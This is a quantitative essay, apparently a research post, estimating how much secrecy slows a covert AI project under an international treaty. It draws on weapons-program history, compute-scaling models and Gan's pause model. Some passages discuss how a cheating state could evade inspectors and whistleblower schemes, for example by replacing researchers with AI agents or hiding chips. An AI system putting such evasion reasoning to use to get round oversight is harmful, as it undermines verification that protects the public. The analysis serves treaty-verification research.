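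A member of MIRI's team guessed that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at perhaps 33% of the current rate, so the same progress would take about three times as long. The author called such figures "uncertain gut estimates", and nobody has tested them.

That factor of three isn't an estimate of the secrecy penalty, because the guess is about what happens when everyone else in the field keeps working. A hidden project would have only a small part of that workforce, though it might recruit some of the 500. The guess is more useful for inspectors, because checking what 500 known people are doing is manageable. MIRI suggests placing auditors inside former AI research companies, much as the US government keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

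Such a list would become less useful over time. A project that lasted fourteen years, as the one in *AI 2040* might, could train students who were still children when inspectors drew up the list. They would lack experience with the largest models, but by the end they could have ten years of practice on hidden chips. Inspectors would also have to watch graduates who stopped publishing after a promising start, though many people leave research for ordinary reasons.

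MIRI's team expects recruiting experts to be a serious obstacle for groups without state backing. When a commenter asked how a treaty could stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence, MIRI's author answered that few people have the necessary skills and that most would face strong pressure not to help. The commenter thought a surprisingly high number might defect if governments banned their field.

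### Work without customers

Commercial AI companies learn from their users, who find faults and try things the developers hadn't thought of. They also earn money to pay for the next model. A covert project has neither the feedback nor the income. Weapons programs are a poor guide to the effect of this loss, because even an open bomb program has no paying customers. The loss would be an additional disadvantage of secrecy for AI.

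The American biological weapons program shows what can happen when the military takes little interest in the weapons being developed for it. The program built a complete system for research, production and testing, but never a weapon that fitted the armed forces' plans. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it lacked someone like Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project and kept its political support and funding secure. Without such a person, projects stopped and started.

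Like a covert weapons program, a covert AI project would depend on a few officials, because very few could know about it. If an official who backed it lost office, the money might stop. The project would also lack revenue and feedback from customers. A government can replace the revenue more easily than the feedback, though commercial companies in the same country could supply some feedback, such as records of how customers use their models. The project would still lack reactions to anything its own model could do that public models couldn't, which is the feedback it would need most as it moved ahead.

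### AI agents as substitute staff

Watching a few hundred experts works only while people do the research, and recent figures suggest that this is changing.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. Anthropic made these ratings with its own models and sells Claude, so the figures need independent checks.

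The independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but the weapons literature would predict this kind of failure, because experienced researchers find it hard to write down how they judge which results are worth having.

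More code also doesn't mean more finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. OpenAI announced that month that it had built an "automated research intern" for tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

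If agents become good researchers, they would remove several of the difficulties described above. A project with a copy of such a model would need no teachers and would avoid the losses that Aum Shinrikyo suffered when it moved. Agents need no background checks or cover stories, and nobody would notice their absence from conferences.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns against a similar argument in biology. She thinks it is a mistake to expect new equipment to let unskilled people do skilled work, because users still have to learn how to make it work. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a summary of her book by a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds her too optimistic that future biotechnology won't greatly weaken the barriers. Her argument seems weaker for AI agents than for laboratory machines, since an agent can in principle find and correct its own mistakes. But the agents that Kirgis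 and colleagues tested couldn't do this well enough.

AI agents would also help an open program, and they need chips, which a covert project lacks. Suppose a state could reach its goal openly in four years, and secrecy adds two years for lack of chips and two for lack of skilled staff. The hidden program takes eight years, twice as long, so the penalty is 2. If agents remove the staff delay and save either program a year of work, the open program takes three years and the hidden one five, and the penalty falls to about 1.7. But if running the agents uses so many chips that the hidden program's experiments take another year, it takes six years and the penalty is 2 again, because the longer chip delay offsets the gain from removing the staff delay.

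### Insiders who talk

The National Academies considered information from insiders the surest way to find hidden nuclear weapons or material. The best-known case is that of Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear center, who told a British newspaper in 1986 about weapons work that Israel had never declared. Israel jailed him for 18 years. Outsiders generally believe that Israel had built its first bombs almost two decades earlier, so his disclosure came far too late to prevent the program, which continued.

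Other programs leaked much sooner. Fuchs and others told the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project while it was still under way, despite background checks and strict limits on what Los Alamos staff could say. Even Iraq and North Korea have had high-level defectors.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.1% chance per year of telling a foreign government, and that each decides independently:

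| People who know | Chance that someone talks within a year | Chance that nobody talks in five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 63% | Under 1% |
| 300 | 26% | 22% |
| 100 | 10% | 61% |
| 30 | 3% | 86% |

The 0.1% risk is an invented figure, and Iraq's record suggests it is too high for a police state. Thousands of scientists worked on Iraq's nuclear program, yet Western analysts missed its electromagnetic plants until after the Gulf War. Many staff may not have known what they were building, and those who did had good reason to fear the regime. If the risk were ten times lower, a group of 1,000 would be about as likely to keep the secret as the group of 100 in the table.

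Governments could try to raise a cheater's risk of exposure. The National Academies discuss "societal verification", in which states make it a crime to take part in banned work, require people to report it to an international commission, and promise immunity to those who come forward. Inspectors can also ask for confidential interviews, as the IAEA does. A cheating government would screen its staff but could never be certain that all of them would stay loyal.

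Baker and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with private channels for reporting only violations of the agreement. The value of these channels depends on how many people are involved in the cheating and how loyal they are. The value of interviews depends on whether those people can lie convincingly. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them. The proposal also has to protect people from their own governments. Baker and colleagues cite reports of AI companies suppressing whistleblowers even with no treaty in place.

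Whistleblower schemes would probably work best in countries where people can travel, speak to reporters and find another job. A government in such a country might worry that whistleblowers would expose its own violations sooner than a rival's. Offers of asylum and money could reduce this imbalance, but they would also attract false reports from people who wanted to leave.

AI agents would weaken whistleblower schemes everywhere. A project that replaced 1,000 researchers with agents and 30 supervisors would move from the top row of the table to the bottom row, unless the people who supplied its chips and electricity also knew what these were for.

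## A fixed goal compared with a moving frontier

Scarce chips, scattered sites and isolated staff all slow a covert project, but how much the delay matters depends on the goal. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, so a state that gets its first one after fifteen years has much the same weapon it would have had after five. By contrast, an AI system that would lead the world this year may be worse than models anyone can download for free by the time a slow project finishes it.

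Delay therefore harms an AI project more than it harms a bomb program while the open frontier keeps moving, and much less if an agreement has frozen the frontier. The length of the delay depends mostly on how much a shortage of chips slows research.

### What delay costs

A slow bomb program costs more and gives inspectors longer to find it, but its goal stays where it was.

With AI the goal usually moves. Suppose a hidden project starts level with the open frontier and works s times more slowly than open developers do at full speed. Meanwhile the open developers carry on at some fraction v of full speed. After t years, the hidden project's lead, in years of open progress, is:

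lead = t × (1/s − v)

Suppose a hidden AI project progresses at one-fourteenth of the open developers' full speed (s = 14). If the open developers keep going at full speed (v = 1), the project falls about eleven months further behind them every year. If they have stopped (v = 0), the same project with the same chips gains a little under a month on them every year. A covert program to build a first bomb has no equivalent of v, because its goal stays fixed whatever other programs do.

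Some AI goals are closer to the fixed goal of building a bomb. A model that could guide an unskilled person through making a dangerous virus would be a threat whether or not better models existed, unless the better models had also improved vaccines. A model that finds flaws in software would lose its value to an attacker faster, because defenders with a stronger model could find and repair the same flaws first.

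### A worked example

The hidden project in *AI 2040* has 500,000 H100-equivalents, against about 100 million that the rest of the world uses openly for AI research. Its hidden share of research compute is 0.5%, a ratio of 200 to 1. If the speed of research varies as compute to the power a, then:

slowdown = (open compute / hidden compute)^a

At a = 1, halving the compute halves the speed, and at a = 0, compute has no effect on speed. The table uses three values in between. It also includes larger hidden stocks that the AI Futures Project or its readers have discussed, and the stock that would reduce the slowdown to 4, the rough ceiling for Iraq's enrichment program.

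| a | 500,000 hidden | 1.5 million hidden | 2.8 million hidden | Chips needed for a slowdown of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 14 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 million |
| 0.7 | 41 | 19 | 12 | 14 million |

At a = 0.3, the covert project does about as badly as Iraq or slightly better. At a = 0.5, it does worse unless it hides more than twice as many chips as the top of the AI Futures Project's range.

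These slowdowns compare the hidden project with the whole open field, treated as one laboratory that shares everything. The secrecy penalty compares the hidden project with the same state's open program. If China could openly use 10 million H100-equivalents for research, the ratio would be 20 to 1, and the penalty would be 2.5, 4.5 or 8.1 for the three values of a. But the slowdowns, which are larger, are a fairer match for Iraq's 4, because that number also compares a weak state with the leader of its day.

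### How far chips limit research

The power a is an assumption. Nobody has measured it for frontier AI, and the published evidence is compatible with almost any value between 0 and 1.

The low value comes from ordinary research spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that labour accounts for about 70% of American research and development costs, leaving 30%, or 0.3, for everything else. That figure covers all industries, and AI companies spend far more on computing than a typical laboratory spends on equipment. Forecasters' informal guesses for AI include 0.4 and 0.5, some of them based on interviews with researchers.

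The most direct attempt at measurement is Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which estimates how easily companies can replace chips with staff. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company short of chips can largely make up for it with more or better researchers. If it is below 1, extra researchers help less and less. At 0, researchers and chips are needed in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

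Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and they looked at how far the companies shifted towards it. They got two opposite answers:

- When they counted research compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so chips and staff were good substitutes.
- When they counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

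The difference comes from the growth of the models. Chips got cheaper, but an experiment at the frontier got more expensive.

Both numbers are weak evidence. They come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this could badly distort the estimate based on frontier experiments, since it implies that every company could always run the same number of them.

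Under the experiments version, a hidden project that tried to match the open frontier's largest models could run 200 times fewer experiments at that size. If it settled for smaller models, it could run just as many experiments relative to the size of its models, but what it learned might not hold at the frontier.

Other modelling leans towards a high value of a. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* has the speed of software progress depend almost entirely on experiment compute once AI does much of the work. It adds that a real tenfold cut in compute would probably slow progress more than the model predicts, because a team sometimes has to start gathering experimental results from scratch. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI doing AI research, leaves out experiment compute but acknowledges that it could be a bottleneck.

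Some steps take the same time however many chips a project has, which reduces the slowdown. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that a US national project could bring the growth of training runs forward by about two years. They warned that more money can't easily shorten the trial runs needed before a much larger model. Such steps would delay a hidden project and an open one equally. But even if they took up half of the open program's schedule, the slowdown at a = 0.5 would fall only from 14 to 7.6.

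### Free algorithms from outside

The worked example assumes that the hidden project finds every new method itself. Suppose instead that some share of the open field's new methods leaks to it without any work on its part, and that it spends its effort finding the rest. Its speed is then the leaked share plus 1/s. The leaked shares below are the AI Futures Project's guesses for its three levels of secrecy.

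| Share of new methods that leaks | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.9 | 14 | 41 |
| 14% | 2.9 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| 47% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 67% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For the three values of a in turn, the slowdown falls below Iraq's 4 once 5%, 18% or 23% of new methods leak. Leaks also make the value of a matter much less. Once two-thirds of the methods have leaked, it hardly matters how much a lack of chips slows the project's own research.

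Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, yet they have trailed them by an average of about seven months since 2023, and Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* describes them as not far behind in model intelligence. If they had depended on their own research alone, the gap should have widened every year, so they have probably drawn on others' work too. But these companies don't have to hide, so a covert project might not keep up as well.

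The table also understates the hidden project's disadvantage, because it counts only methods. Better models also come from more chips, and researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* says that the effective compute used for training has recently grown about tenfold a year. Berg and Ho put the growth in physical compute at about fourfold a year, which leaves about 2.5-fold a year for better algorithms.

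Comparisons within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of open models imply a faster rate, about 3.5-fold a year. Over ten years, the slower rate would cut the compute needed for a given result about 10,000-fold, and the faster rate about 280,000-fold.

Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and occasionally 10-fold. A forecast that assumes a steady yearly rate could be off by a year or more if a large improvement came early.

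On a logarithmic scale, a 2.5-fold gain is 40% of a tenfold one. A hidden project that received every new method but never got another chip would therefore advance at only about 40% of the open pace, a slowdown by a factor of 2.5. That is below Iraq's figure, but only because better methods currently supply so much of the growth. If a treaty held methods to a tenth of the growth and let chips supply the rest, the slowdown would be about tenfold even if companies published everything. This is why the AI Futures Project prefers scaling chips and holding back algorithms.

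### Falling compute needs

Better algorithms don't help a project with few chips catch up if everyone has them. In the worked example, if everyone's chips become ten times as useful, the ratio is still 200 to 1, and 200^0.5 is still about 14.

Falling compute needs help the hidden project in two circumstances. One is when extra chips stop being useful to the open field. At a = 0.5, the slowdown drops below 4 if open researchers can't use more than 8 million H100-equivalents. At a = 0.7, the threshold is 3.6 million. Companies are still buying chips as fast as they can, which suggests they don't think they are near that limit.

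If a covert project's goal is fixed, better algorithms can eventually make up for its shortage of chips. Work that occupies all 100 million research chips at the start would fit on the 500,000 hidden ones after algorithms improve 200-fold, which takes 5.8 years at 2.5-fold a year and 4.2 years at 3.5-fold. The open frontier will have moved a long way by then, but that wouldn't matter to a project that sought only a particular dangerous capability.

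Those times assume that the rest of the world keeps finding better methods and that the hidden project gets them. If the project had to find them all itself, 14 times more slowly, the same 200-fold improvement would take 60 to 80 years. If an agreement cut open research to a tenth of its old pace and the project borrowed from it, the improvement would take 42 to 58 years.

A project with few chips may also find the less useful kind of improvement. Epoch AI combined three techniques that don't depend on large amounts of compute and tested them on a small model. The gain was equivalent to using about 3.5 times as much compute, which is useful but much smaller than the gain Epoch AI found for techniques that do depend on compute. The important question for a covert project is whether compute-dependent techniques that others discover will work on a few hundred thousand chips.

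Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that any agreement needs to come soon, because dangerous AI systems will need less and less hardware. Once such a system fits on the hardware of a university laboratory, governments that don't trust each other won't be able to make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. He thinks this leaves a few decades to reach an agreement, and that stopping the trend altogether might take authoritarian measures.

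### AI agents as staff

The power law assumes that the hidden project has as many good researchers as the open field, but it will have fewer. AI agents could do the work of the missing researchers. The project would then be attempting what economists and forecasters already debate as a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* concludes that the first systems able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months, without any more chips. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. Forethought thinks there are plausible ways around both obstacles, because better algorithms also let experiments and training need less computation. It also thinks efficiency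 could rise by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before reaching its limits.

Whitfill and Wu are more doubtful. In their model, if chips and staff are poor substitutes for each other, progress on a fixed stock of chips becomes runaway only if new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this condition fairly implausible, since it would mean that human researchers alone could set off runaway progress.

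These arguments are mostly about a leading company, which has many more chips than a cheater could hide. In one example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, chips and staff count equally and are slightly worse than even substitutes. A laboratory with unlimited AI researchers and no extra chips then speeds up at most 32-fold. If it had 200 times fewer chips, its ceiling would also fall 200-fold, to 16% of the open field's pace with human staff. The slowdown would be 28-fold without agents and at best 6-fold with them, which is still worse than Iraq's.

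The AI researchers Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* gave a wider range. They guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were. Agents could remove subtle bugs, stop failing experiments early and choose better ones to run, though some of the researchers expected little from this. A 3.5-fold speed-up would reduce a 14-fold slowdown to 4-fold.

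*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary company with the same chips as a normal one but a fifth of the staff, each working 50 times more slowly. Anyone who expects this company to achieve far less should also expect fast, numerous agents to achieve far more. But if it would do nearly as well, then chips must set the pace, and agents would do little for a hidden project.

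The comparison so far assumes that the hidden project has agents and the open developers don't. In a race, the open developers would have agents too, and 200 times as many chips to run them on. Their extra compute would then provide more researchers as well as more experiments. By one informal estimate, a fivefold cut in compute slows algorithmic progress about twofold today, but would slow it about 3.5-fold once AI does all the research. That corresponds to a = 0.78, at which a 200-fold gap in chips would slow the hidden project's progress about 60-fold. So agents reduce the hidden project's disadvantage only if an agreement keeps them out of open research.

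### A frozen frontier

Freezing the frontier probably slows the hidden project, which has fewer new methods to borrow, but any progress it still makes becomes a lead.

*AI 2040* has a pause of this kind from 2035 to 2040. A hidden project that started level with the open frontier and worked alone for those five years would gain a lead equal to about 12 months of open progress at a = 0.3, four months at 0.5 and six weeks at 0.7. Four months could be a very large lead if the pause comes when AI is doing the research and so accelerating progress.

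Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, put numbers on how this danger changes during a pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. If the leader stops, there is less left to copy as the gap narrows, and the follower has to finish on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to cover a six-month lag. When the follower's own speed is constant, the catch-up time is:

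T = ln(1 + δG/r) / δ

Here G is the gap when the leader stops, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and r is the speed of the follower's own research.

In the full model r is not constant. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, and uses a power of 0.5, so research capacity doubles every year. If both countries obey the pause, the gap stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to do it with:

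| Months into the pause when cheating starts | Catch-up time (months) | Slowest average detection time that still deters cheating (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 |

The detection times look lenient because a country caught cheating gains nothing. Its rival restarts, and both return to the race they had agreed to avoid. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of detection within the 12 months is enough to deter cheating. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster and cost more. With Gan's baseline costs, the inspections stop being worth paying for after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the two countries never reach an agreement. If compute doubles every three months instead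 of six, the limit is 10.9 months.

The dates are unreliable, as Gan more or less says. The value that each government puts on winning is invented. The initial lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, so the results do not independently support its scenario. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress comes from copying; Gan's figure of 81% for its initial progress follows from the other assumptions. The finding that catch-up time shrinks is more reliable, since it requires only that the cheater's compute keeps growing while the frontier stands still.

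A covert project differs on that condition from Gan's follower, which faces no secrecy penalty. The follower secretly resumes its normal program, and its number of chips grows throughout the pause. It resembles a country that misuses its declared data centers without inspectors noticing. A project limited to chips it hid beforehand has no such growth.

Gan's follower does its own research at about 13% of the leader's pace, equivalent to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. For a covert project at that pace, with constant compute, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of about 15 months. With 0.5% of the leader's compute, and so a pace of 7%, it gives about 20 months. The catch-up time would be the same whether the project began in the first month of the pause or the twenty-fourth, but it would lengthen as the chips wore out. If the project couldn't copy any of the leader's methods, it would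 need more than five years.

This helps to explain a disagreement about whether compute should keep growing during a pause. The AI Futures Project wants growth because it makes any hidden stock of chips a smaller share of the total. *Additional research for Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's criticism that the extra chips are "dry tinder", because their owners could quickly turn them to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. Growth weakens a cheater who has only hidden chips but strengthens one who can use declared chips. Which danger is worse depends on how well inspectors can monitor declared data centers.

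A follower that catches up with a frozen frontier may not gain much from that alone. In Gan's model, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for the full 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts, in month 39.6. It overtakes the follower after the restart because it has more compute. The follower's secret lead is decisive only if it can use that lead before the leader overtakes it, for example to disable the leader's computers.

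A slowly advancing frontier would be harder to overtake than one that has stopped. In Gan's calibration, a leader that puts about 0.9% of its compute into research, instead of the 50% it would use at full speed, stays ahead of the follower indefinitely. Open developers who share their results would stay ahead of a hidden project with 500,000 chips if they kept somewhat more chips than that working on the same problems.
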